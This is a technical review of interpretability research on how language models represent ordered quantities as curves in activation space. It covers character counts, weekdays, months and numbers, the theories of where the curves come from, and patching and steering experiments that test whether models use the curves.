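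*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* found more varied results for bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. One-dimensional curves tiled by dictionary units appeared when the model could tell the value from the token itself. Values that required combining information from several positions had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. The character count seems to be an exception, since it forms a curve even though a model can obtain it only by adding up many tokens. Line breaks may be a favourable case because they are so common in training data.

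Heads in Qwen3 4B twisted the indentation curve 4 to 10 times as strongly as heads in the Gemma models, and they kept the values in order. The Qwen3 4B heads that twisted numeric values mostly failed to keep them in order. A bent curve in the residual stream is therefore not a reliable sign that some head rotates it the way Claude's boundary heads do.

### How the curve forms during training

Researchers examined Claude and the open models after training. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer while it learned to break lines in synthetic text of one fixed width. The model's performance improved suddenly, at the same time as an ordered, one-dimensional curve for the character count emerged.

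Chaudhari also removed the count subspace at different stages of training, because coincidence in time doesn't show that the model depends on the curve. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace increasingly raised the loss and suppressed line-break predictions, which shows that the model came to depend on the subspace gradually.

During the transition, the attention weights changed mainly along a few directions, and the loss landscape briefly had a direction of negative curvature. This is the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights and is unrelated to κ. Both are signs of an escape from a saddle point, a place where the loss is nearly flat but falls away in some directions. The transition was slower when the initial weights were smaller. Every line had the same width, so the small model could learn when to break a line from the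 count alone. Claude's boundary heads instead compare the count with a width that varies.

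## What curvature says about the computation that reads it

Researchers have found the attention heads that read the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For most other features they have only the curve, and its bends are uncertain evidence of what later layers do with it, because a curve can bend for several reasons. Bending lets later layers compute more functions of the value, and it fits many distinguishable values into few dimensions. It can also result from how often words occur together in the training text, whether or not any later layer uses the bend.

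### What a linear reader can compute

Attention heads and MLP blocks both start by multiplying the normalised activation by a matrix, so the first numbers they compute are weighted sums of its components. If the activation moves along a curve γ(t), each of these numbers is a function

f(t) = w · γ(t) + b,

where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. On a straight line, position along the line is the only function a reader can compute, apart from scaling and shifting it. On a circle, the reader can compute any wave with one cycle per turn. In general, a curve with embedding dimension k offers k independent functions plus the constant, so each dimension that the curve bends into adds one function. The extra functions of release date that the Manifold Probe recovered are examples.

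In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley argue that a model might bend a simple range of values so that linear readouts can recover more functions of those values. Suppose z runs from 0 to 1 and each value needs a vector of length 1. An arc in two dimensions makes z linearly readable, with one coordinate proportional to z and another that keeps the length fixed. To make every polynomial up to order p readable, the model can give 1, z, z², …, zᵖ one coordinate each. With the extra coordinate for length, the curve uses p + 2 dimensions. Their working hypothesis is that networks arrange their representations to make linear readouts as expressive as possible, but their experiments test other parts of the theory. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues take a similar view of geometry. They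 treat whole functions over a manifold, such as belief distributions, as features, and extend linear probing to extract them.

MLP blocks apply a nonlinear function, roughly a threshold, to the weighted sum, so the shape of the curve determines which sets of values a single unit can pick out. On a straight line, a unit that switches on when f(t) is positive can separate early values from late ones, but it can't select the middle. On a circle, it can select any one unbroken stretch, such as Saturday and Sunday. With k harmonics, f(t) crosses zero at most 2k times per turn, so the unit can respond to as many as k separate stretches. A weekday curve with two harmonics would let one unit respond only to Monday and Thursday.

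Neuroscientists have studied the same relation in populations of brain cells. A tuning curve describes how a cell's average firing depends on a property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of an edge. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that narrower tuning curves make the population's responses trace a more curved manifold that spans more dimensions.

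The harmonic formula for κ shows which kind of curvature increases. Suppose many cells with bell-shaped tuning curves evenly cover a circular variable.

| Standard deviation of the tuning curves | Dimensions for 95% of the variance | Total turning | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radian | 2 | 1.2 turns | 1.15 |
| 0.2 radians | 14 | 6.1 turns | 1.63 |

Narrower tuning multiplies the dimension by seven and the total turning by five, but it raises the normalised curvature by less than 50%. A curve's embedding dimension is a better guide than κ to how many functions can be read from it.

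Curvature also has no direct effect on how well a reader can tell two neighbouring values apart. Fisher information, the usual measure of this, is the sensitivity of the response to a small change in the stimulus, relative to the noise. For independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, it equals |γ′(t)|², the squared speed of the curve, which involves no second derivative. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that tuning width can therefore change the geometry without changing how Fisher information is distributed over the stimuli.

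### The effect of linear maps on κ

The strongest limit on inferring how a model reads a manifold from its curvature is that an invertible linear map can change the curvature κ without changing which functions can be read from the manifold. For example, stretching the circle (cos t, sin t) threefold in one direction gives the ellipse (3 cos t, sin t). The circle's curvature is 1 everywhere, while the ellipse's ranges from 1/9 on its flat sides to 3 at its sharp ends. But a reader with weights w₁ and w₂ on the circle gets the same output from the ellipse with weights w₁/3 and w₂. The same is true of any invertible matrix A, because a reader can replace w with (Aᵀ)⁻¹w.

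No linear map can bend a straight line, so the distinction between zero and nonzero curvature is meaningful for linear readers in a way that the size of κ is not. Invertible linear maps also preserve the embedding dimension.

Stretching the curve matters if the noise doesn't stretch with it. A reader that uses a direction in which the curve is short needs large weights, which amplify whatever else the activation contains in that direction. Researchers can account for this by rescaling the space so that the noise is equally strong in every direction, then computing κ. The result is the same after any invertible linear map, because the map transforms the noise along with the curve. But it depends on what the researcher counts as noise, which for a reader of weekdays includes every other concept in the text.

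The training objective for word embeddings can leave κ undetermined. Methods such as word2vec learn a word vector and a context vector for each word, and the loss depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Multiplying all the word vectors by A and all the context vectors by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ changes none of these products, so the circle of months could have been a long ellipse with the same loss. Karkada and colleagues note that the objective fixes the geometry of the word vectors only up to a linear transformation. To predict a definite shape, they assume a starting point for training that keeps the two sets of vectors in balance.

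In an attention head, multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix B and W_K by (Bᵀ)⁻¹ also leaves every score (W_Q x) · (W_K y) unchanged. Many models rotate queries and keys according to token position, which restricts the choice of B but still allows some stretching. The curvature of W_Q γ(t) and the near-perfect cosine similarity that Gurnee and colleagues measured inside a boundary head are therefore partly arbitrary, although the attention scores are not. The curve W_KᵀW_Q γ(t) avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the weights are divided between the two matrices. It still contains everything the head uses from γ(t) to compute its scores.

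A report on what a reader can use should give κ and the embedding dimension of the curve after the reader's matrix, because that matrix can also remove dimensions. For example, two heads might read the earlier rippled curve, (cos t, sin t, 0.3 cos 2t), from the residual stream. One head's matrix removes the third coordinate, which leaves a plain circle. The other's removes the second, which leaves (cos t, 0.3 cos 2t), a piece of a parabola that the point travels along and back, so t and −t coincide and no later step in that head can separate them.

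Invertible maps also preserve whether some linear map slides the curve along itself, sending γ(t) to γ(t + ε) for every t. Boundary heads depend on this sliding. A curve made of complete harmonics allows it, because turning the plane of the nth harmonic by an angle nε moves every point forward by ε. Sliding is possible when a reader that can compute f(t) can also compute f(t + ε). A researcher can test for it by fitting a single linear map that takes each centroid to the one a few values later, then checking the fit on held-out values. The test needs many more values than dimensions. In six dimensions, 150 character counts are enough, but seven weekdays would fit perfectly whatever their arrangement.

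### Packing many values into few dimensions

According to the capacity account, ripples arise from the need to keep many values distinct without using many dimensions or very long vectors. Part of this follows from geometry alone. If a curve of length L stays within a distance R of the origin, its total turning is at least L/R − 2 radians. (Integrating γ · dT/ds by parts along the curve gives this bound.) Suppose the points for the 150 character counts are spaced R/10 apart. The curve is then about 15R long and must turn through at least 13 radians, or about two full turns. Finer resolution requires a longer curve and therefore more total turning, but it doesn't require a high κ at any particular point.

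Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the role of dimension with the toy circle of 150 unit vectors. They start with a matrix X of the similarities they want, which has a narrow peak in each row. The columns of the matrix square root of X are 150 vectors with exactly these similarities. Keeping only the five leading eigenvectors of X gives the best five-dimensional least-squares approximation. Each row of X is a shifted copy of the row before, so its eigenvectors are harmonics, and the approximation keeps only a constant and the two lowest harmonics.

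Because these terms have nearly equal strength, the similarity of two vectors an angle θ apart on the circle is about

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

It falls from 1 at 0 degrees to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. The full matrix doesn't have these bands of negative and positive values. They appear because two harmonics can't form a narrow peak, much as a sharp edge in a signal gets ripples when the high frequencies are missing.

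A simulation produces the same pattern without starting from a matrix. It places 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and numbers them in a circle. Each point attracts the six nearest in number on either side and repels all the others. After every step, the program returns the points to the sphere. The points settle into a rippled loop whose similarity matrix has two rings. Increasing the dimension or narrowing the range of attraction adds ripples. In three dimensions the loop looks like the seam of a baseball, much like the curves that Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley found for colours, years and dates.

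The simulation is weaker evidence about language models than the resemblance suggests. Gurnee and colleagues chose the range of attraction to match the error of their character-count classifiers, and nothing in the forces corresponds to a language model's loss. They also point out that a linear map can slide the curve in Claude along itself, and the same is true of the curve from the toy matrix, but no linear map does this for a generic curve from the simulation. Packing explains the ripples, but boundary heads also need the regular harmonic structure.

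The idea is older than the character-count study. In a 2023 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah and Batson considered many features spaced evenly around a circle. Each input activates the features near a random angle, and a length scale determines how near they have to be. They trained a small autoencoder on these inputs and varied the length scale. They called their results extremely preliminary and suspected that training had failed at the smallest scale. Gurnee and colleagues credit Olah with predicting ripples of this kind and Gorton with later observing them in Inception v1, a vision model, among features that detect curved lines at different orientations.

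### Harmonics from word statistics

Karkada and colleagues explain the same harmonics without referring to any computation that reads them. They start with how often two months appear near each other in text, which depends mainly on the time between them. January and February, for example, are about as strongly associated as June and July. They call this translation symmetry.

For a pair of words i and j, the relevant statistic is approximately

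log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) ),

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. It is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. Training makes the dot products of word vectors approximate a matrix of these values, and the leading eigenvectors of the matrix become the principal components of the vectors. For the twelve months, translation symmetry makes each row of the matrix a shifted copy of the row before. Its eigenvectors are therefore harmonics, exactly as in the toy circle of 150 vectors.

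The strength of each harmonic depends on how quickly the association fades with distance. Let the months take evenly spaced positions from −1 to 1, with the ends joined, and let the association fall as exp(−distance/σ), including repeated trips around the year. The amplitude of the nth harmonic is then, up to a common factor and for many values,

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + π²σ²n²) ).

When σ is 1, the association fades over about six months, and the second harmonic has 52 per cent of the amplitude of the first. When σ is 0.1, the association fades over less than three weeks, and that figure rises to 89 per cent. The loop is therefore nearly a plain circle when associations are long-range, and becomes strongly rippled as their range shortens. For concepts with two ends, such as historical years, the components are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles.

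Karkada and colleagues estimated the range of association from English Wikipedia and compared the predicted shapes with word vectors trained on the same text. The formula predicts that any two principal components trace a Lissajous curve, the path of a point oscillating at two different frequencies in perpendicular directions. The word vectors for years and calendar dates trace such curves. The second harmonic also gives the months a saddle shape in three dimensions, which explains the rise and fall that the two-dimensional plots of the weekday and month circles did not show. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have similar shapes for months and years, but this match is less direct because it covers a single language model and the researchers did not use its training text to make the prediction.

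The account also explains why a linear probe can recover a date from a bent curve. To read position on a closed loop, the probe has to approximate a function that rises steadily and then drops back where the scale restarts. Each added harmonic improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced values on such a loop, the upper bound on the squared error of a probe using r components shrinks as 1/r. For positions on a surface, the bound shrinks as 1/√r. In word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, the error on the training years fell at the predicted rate.

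The limit on the error depends on the amplitudes only in that the harmonics must appear in order of size. The probe can rescale each component, so a gently rippled loop and a strongly rippled one have the same limit for the same r. This supports the argument from linear maps, because the decoding result depends on the number of harmonics and not on κ.

### Months without month pairs

The circle of months seems to reflect more than how often months occur together, because it remains when that information is removed. Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts. In 1,000-dimensional word vectors for a 25,000-word vocabulary, the months still formed a circle in the right order (with "May" left out when finding the plane), and their similarities were close to the ones the researchers had erased.

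Other seasonal words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". The time of year is a hidden variable that affects many rows of the matrix at once. The corresponding eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erased block has only 144 entries. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

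The experiment changed entries in a matrix of counts, although the study's abstract describes it as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. Deleting those sentences would also have changed the counts between months and seasonal words. The researchers did not retrain a language model on altered text. The result shows that the circle of months in word vectors is a property of a large part of the vocabulary, and it would be surprising if language models learned nothing from the same regularities.

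### A circle that fades as dimensions are added

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) combine word statistics with limited capacity. They trained an autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word has a vector, and the network adds the vectors of the words in the passage. It then tests for a particular word by taking the dot product of that word's vector with the sum, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero.

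Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between word vectors can help when the words occur together, whereas in earlier toy models it was noise that the network should keep small. "December" in a passage makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive dot product between their vectors improves the estimate for "Christmas". In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" close to the months they usually accompany.

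The circle depended on the shortage of dimensions. With more dimensions, the month vectors became nearly perpendicular and lost their circular arrangement, while Roman numerals stayed in order up to a higher number of dimensions. In a simpler test with twelve artificial features that had cyclic correlations, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular. The correlations were the same throughout, so they can't explain the circle on their own. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect to a shortage of dimensions, because sharing directions allows smaller weights. Adding this penalty restored clusters of related words in the larger networks.

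Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on tasks in which the inputs had no correlations. One network added numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face. Another received two US cities and predicted the compass direction from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once. The first network nevertheless formed circles, and the second formed a map. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities from this map with an R² of 0.98.

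The second network relied on the map: keeping only the two coordinate directions in the city vectors lowered its accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them lowered it to 22 per cent. In these cases, the geometry comes from what the task requires later layers to compute, as the readout argument predicts.

Translation symmetry still has a role in the clock task, but it appears only when the two inputs, a and b, and the answer, a + b, are considered together. If a and b are independent and evenly distributed on the cycle, each is also independent of the answer, so counts of word pairs would miss the symmetry.

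### Where the accounts agree and conflict

For calendar words, the accounts are largely compatible. The toy circle of 150 vectors and the theory of word statistics both use the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose rows are shifted copies. But Gurnee and colleagues fill the matrix with the similarities that a reader would need to distinguish values, while Karkada and colleagues take the similarities from text. A model could acquire its month circle from word statistics and later learn to do arithmetic with it. Karkada and colleagues treat the origin of a geometry and its use in computation as separate questions.

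Character counts are harder to explain with word statistics. "Forty-two characters into the line" is not a word, so it has no frequency of occurring near "forty-three characters into the line". The hidden-variable version of the theory doesn't fit easily either, because it needs many words that are each more common at a particular value, as "ski" is in winter, and few words are more common in the middle of a line. Newlines do depend on the count, but in text with many line widths they depend on the difference between width and count, which is a symmetry between two variables. That symmetry might help to explain why a head can slide one curve along the other, but this explanation doesn't follow from the published theorems.

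Ripples can also arise without correlations between words, as they do for position in a text. Gurnee and colleagues cite GPT-2's learned position vectors as one of the earliest observations of ringing and of a rippled helix. Every full-length training text contains each position exactly once, so all pairs of positions occur together equally often. Like positions, the rows and columns of tables have no words of their own, and they form similar curves in Claude. The capacity and readout accounts therefore have more support for these quantities.

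The Claude curve is also not exactly translation-symmetric, since the dictionary units respond to wider ranges at higher counts. This is compatible with an explanation based on resolution, because counting errors accumulate along a line, which makes distinguishing 141 from 142 less useful than distinguishing 41 from 42.

Ringing offers a more specific test. If the amplitudes fall as 1/n, as they do when word associations have a long range, the similarity between values on a closed loop decreases steadily all the way to the opposite side, however many harmonics the model keeps. Ringing therefore requires the amplitudes of the kept harmonics to fall more slowly. A researcher who finds ringing in a month circle could check whether the associations in the training text have a short enough range to produce it. If they don't, word statistics alone don't fully explain the ringing.

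The accounts also predict different results for models that researchers could train to test them. The table gives the expected result if each cause acted alone.

| Change in training | Limited capacity | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|
| More dimensions, same text | Months become closer to perpendicular, and turning angles rise towards 120 degrees | Turning angles settle at a value that the text determines |
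| Text in which associations between months fade faster, same number of dimensions | Little change | Higher harmonics become stronger relative to the first |
| A task that requires finer distinctions, same word counts | Longer curve with more total turning | No change |

For the first row, if associations fade over six months, the amplitude formula gives a turning angle of about 96 degrees at every month in the full space, compared with 30 degrees on a plain circle. Sampling noise also pushes turning angles towards 120 degrees, so the experiment would need enough prompts per month to keep centroid errors well below the distance between neighbouring months.

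## Testing the curve by intervention

A curve can bend in activation space even if no later layer uses the bend. GPT-2 has a clear weekday circle, yet Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly, about as many as guessing would. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change an activation and see how the output changes. Several teams have done this for circles, helices and open curves. Their experiments are good evidence that models read values from the subspaces that contain these curves, but weaker evidence that models use the bend.

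### Swapping one day for another

Engels and colleagues used a weekday task, which pairs each starting day with durations of one to seven days, and a month task, which pairs each starting month with durations of one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

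In the two larger models, they replaced the activation of the starting day's name. They first trained a probe P that maps the first five principal components of the activation onto a unit circle, where day d (numbered from 0 to 6) has the target point

circle(d) = ( cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7 ).

Let W be the matrix that computes the five components, x̄ the average activation over all prompts, and P⁺ the pseudoinverse of P, which maps points on the plane back to the five components. To change the day to d′, they inserted

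x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺( circle(d′) − PWx̄ ).

The published formula omits PW in front of x̄, but the subtraction only works with it. Outside the probe's plane, the new activation equals the average activation. The model therefore can't recover the original day from another part of that activation, and the patch uses nothing from a prompt about day d′ except the label.

The measure was the average difference in output score between the original answer and the new one, over 294 weekday patches and 1,584 month patches. In early layers, patching the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the replacement day, and it usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components. The effect disappeared at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

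A probe fitted in the plane of the SAE's weekday cluster worked nearly as well as the ordinary probe. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it moved the average score difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe. A negative difference favours the new answer. When the researchers applied both layer 8 probes at layer 6, the SAE probe moved the difference to −2.32, while the ordinary probe had no effect.

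Engels and colleagues then inserted points away from the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they tried 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2, and recorded which day got the highest score. That day depended on the angle, so the model uses the point's direction from the centre to determine the day.

This result suggests that the loop's exact curvature is unimportant. A circle of radius 0.5 has four times the κ of a circle of radius 2, but both pass through the same days in the same order, as would a square around the centre. A straight line would not, because it covers less than half a turn as seen from the centre and so can cross the exact angles of at most four days. In this plane, the points have to surround the centre but don't have to lie on a smooth curve.

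### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared moving along a fitted curve with moving in a straight line. They used the splines described earlier, which pass through centroids at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, for weekdays, months, letters and ages. A typical prompt is "What is four letters after m?".

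They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities of the concept's values, plus one category for all other tokens, and averaged them over prompts with the same answer. They then took the square root of every probability and fitted a spline through the resulting points. The distance between two distributions p and q is

d(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2,

known as the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For weekdays, the outputs form a loop because the model puts most of the probability on one day and some of the rest on its neighbours.

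The first two numeric columns of the table show the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The next two show how far, on average, the steered outputs are from the output curve, so lower is better. The last two come from the reverse experiment described below.

| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, manifold steering | Departure, linear steering | R², reverse path | R², straight path |
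|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | above 0.99 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | above 0.99 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The high correlations along the curve are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers supplied the order of the values when they fitted both splines. Suppose the activations for the seven days were perpendicular vectors of equal length, and each output put all its probability on one day. A closed spline through the points in calendar order would then have equal steps in both spaces, so distances along the two curves would correlate perfectly even though neither set of points contains any information about the order of the days.

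The straight-line correlations reveal more about shape. On a regular heptagon, straight-line distances have a correlation of 0.99 with distances around the loop, so the measured 0.89 suggests ripples or uneven spacing. Evenly spaced ages on a straight line would give a correlation of 1, so the measured 0.36 means the curve of ages bends back towards itself.

### Jumps between distant days

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the layer 28 activation with each of 50 points between two centroids, along either the spline or a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability moved steadily from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday along the spline, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. Averaged over the four concepts, linear steering took the outputs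 2.8 times as far from the output curve as spline steering did.

A plain circle wouldn't necessarily produce such jumps. Suppose the seven days' centroids form a regular heptagon of radius 1, and each day's score is the dot product of its centroid with the activation, both measured from the centre. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Monday and Thursday each score 0.05, while Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.20. So the highest-scoring day still changes in calendar order, although the scores are close together.

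If the loop has three harmonics with amplitudes 1, ½ and ⅓, Monday and Thursday each score 0.30 at the halfway point between them, while Tuesday and Wednesday score only 0.04. Neither Tuesday nor Wednesday ever has the highest score, so the output jumps from Monday to Thursday. If the last layers read the activation roughly in this way, the jumps are evidence that they respond to the ripples as well as to the main circle. Nonlinear processing in those layers could also produce jumps, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

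The spline also differs from the straight line in two ways at once, because it curves and it passes through the centroids of the days in between. A useful third path would connect each centroid to the next with a straight segment, so that it passed through the same centroids but bent only at them. If this path worked as well as the spline, the spline's advantage would come from passing through the centroids and not from curving smoothly between them.

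The two kinds of steering should agree where a curve is nearly straight. *PersonaManifold* (2026) shows such a case for the personas a language model can adopt, and recommends using the ratio of along-curve to straight-line distance to judge when following the curve will help. This ratio can't separate the two explanations either, because a curve with a higher ratio usually passes more intermediate centroids.

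Bhalla and colleagues also got smooth changes by interpolating between centroids for colours and temperatures. But smoothness at a late layer is limited evidence about the computation as a whole, since Gupta and colleagues found seven steps instead of a smooth change when they steered the weekday ring at layer 2.

How researchers write the points back into the model also matters. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), a spline fitted in 64 principal components made the target weekday the most likely answer only 29 per cent of the time. The paper attributes this to the method discarding the roughly 4,000 other dimensions. The method would keep those dimensions if it instead added the difference between two points on the spline to the original activation, as Gupta and colleagues did.

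### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and used an optimiser to find activations that would make the model produce each distribution along that path. The search covered the first 32 of the 64 principal components. If the activation curve were only one of many equally good routes, the search might have found a very different one.

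The recovered paths were closer to the activation spline than straight lines were. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for the recovered paths and 0.42 for straight lines. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the optimiser's target was the output, not the activation spline. The match was weakest for ages, with an R² of 0.47. Many activations can produce the same output, so the result also depends on where the search starts and which components it is allowed to change.

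The same approach worked for shapes that Llama learned from the prompt. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk through the grid. They could then steer the predicted position vertically while leaving it almost unchanged horizontally. Word statistics from training can't explain this geometry, because the words had no such arrangement before the prompt.

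In all these tasks, the answer is the concept itself. The curve of activations at layer 28 of 32 may therefore match the curve of outputs because the model has already computed its answer and only has to convert it into a word. Wurgaft and colleagues leave intermediate quantities, which a model uses to compute something else, to future work.

### Beliefs about a mean

In their number experiments, Sarfati and colleagues steered last-layer activations in Llama 3.2 1B halfway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, aiming for an output with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Linear steering gave the right mean but too large a standard deviation, a problem that steering along the curve avoided.

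The normal distribution doesn't force the activations to bend. The logarithm of its probability is −(x − μ)²/2σ², plus a constant. Averaging this expression for μ = 300 and μ = 700 gives the expression for μ = 500 with the same σ, apart from the constant. If Llama's output scores followed the formula everywhere, moving in a straight line between scores would have shifted the mean without broadening the distribution. The broadening must come from departures from the formula, most likely in the tails, where errors in tiny probabilities have little effect on the training loss.

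The model also produces broad outputs without intervention. When the numbers in a prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adapted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. A straight line leaves the curve of activations for a fixed standard deviation, but it may stay near the larger surface of activations for different means and spreads.

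Sarfati and colleagues also steered with the weight vectors of their classifiers for the mean. Steering along a single direction again distorted the distribution. Steering along a path that followed the changing classifier directions kept the spread nearly constant, but only for means between 300 and 500. The curve of weight vectors and the curve of activations have different shapes, so a successful intervention along one doesn't show that the model uses the curvature of the other.

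### The number helix

Numbers provide the best comparison of different curve shapes. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the activation of the number a, measured from the average, as

h(a) = a·v + Σ_T ( cos(2πa/T)·p_T + sin(2πa/T)·q_T ), for T = 2, 5, 10, 100.

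The vectors v, p_T and q_T come from a linear regression on 100 principal components. The first term advances steadily, and the others move in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The researchers call the whole shape a generalised helix.

One test in GPT-J used a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with a fitted point for the right one. The effect was measured as the increase in the right sum's score, using the best layer for each method.

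| Replacement | Rise in the score for a + b | Rise in the score for a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Helix without the linear term | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Principal components, same number as the helix's terms | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with the same number of terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

The polynomial can also bend through up to nine dimensions, but on addition it did less than half as well as the helix because it uses the wrong functions of a. Fitting a helix to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect, so the helix's success isn't just due to the flexibility of nine terms. The helix did worse than principal components on multiplication by 1.5 and two other tasks, which suggests that the models also store information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

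Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating the helices for a and b to produce a helix for a + b. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 form the new helix, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-term fit for a + b predicts the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components do.

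The value of κ for this helix would be misleading. Differentiating twice enlarges the period-2 motion 2,500 times as much as the period-100 motion, so even if the period-2 motion were fifty times smaller, it would contribute fifty times as much to the second derivative. But on whole numbers, the period-2 motion only alternates between two values, one for even numbers and one for odd. Most of the measured curvature could therefore come from bends between whole numbers, where the experiments provide no activations.

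### A circle the model doesn't rotate

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses to add ordinary numbers, then converting 14 into February. The paper tested whether the model adds days by rotating the weekday circle, just as language models may add numbers by rotating a helix, and found that it does not.

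They located the computation by learning small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the subspace for the starting month at the last token changed the answer as expected more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate of this swap fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping a subspace for the answer began to work. The circle was present at the month's own token throughout. At the last token, a probe found a circle for the answer only from layers 22 to 25, after the model had added the two numbers.

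The decisive test is whether the model distinguishes sums that a circle of months would merge, such as 3 and 15, which both mean March. Feucht and colleagues moved the answer subspace from month prompts into ordinary addition prompts, and the model gave different numbers for the two sums. More than 60 per cent of these swaps produced the expected sum or the expected sum plus 100. In the other direction, moving the result of 6 + 8 into a month prompt produced February. For months, these swaps worked about as often as the model answered comparable questions correctly without intervention.

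Switching off 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2 per cent of them, lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that MLP lowered it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of seven or twelve. Probes with these periods, trained only on addition, could also steer answers about days, months and hours, but only with rotations about ten times their normal size, so the probes probably miss part of what the model uses.

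These results don't contradict the patching experiments of Engels and colleagues, even setting aside the difference in models. Changing the circular representation at the day's token can change the answer because later layers read the day from that token. The experiments show where the model stores the input, but not that it rotates the circle to do the addition.

The bends could still help the model convert months to numbers. One of the features the neurons use is whether a number is odd or even. On a plain circle of twelve months, no weighted sum of the coordinates alternates from each month to the next. If the month curve also bends into an alternating pattern, a weighted sum can give this feature directly. An MLP could instead compute it from the plain circle, and the experiments don't show which happens. Feucht and colleagues also tested only one model, and only on questions that count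 forwards.

### Separating bending from position

The weekday patches, like the count swaps by Gurnee and colleagues, change both the concept's value and the local direction of the curve. Removing the whole subspace removes both the value and the curvature. None of these interventions changes only the curvature.

Stretching the subspace would change κ, but linear readers could compensate by adjusting their weights, as in the example of the circle and the ellipse. An experiment on the effect of bending therefore has to change the number of dimensions through which the curve bends, a change that a linear map can't undo.

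The natural control is to straighten the curve while keeping the order and spacing of its points. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the centroids, and let sₖ be the distance to cₖ along the curve, found by adding up the steps from c₁. Choose a unit vector u in the same subspace and define the flattened points

fₖ = c̄ + (sₖ − s̄)·u,

where c̄ and s̄ are averages. For an input with value k, the researcher adds fₖ − cₖ to the activation. This moves the average point onto the line but keeps the other content of that activation. Neighbouring values are as far apart as before, in the same order, and the line through them has zero curvature.

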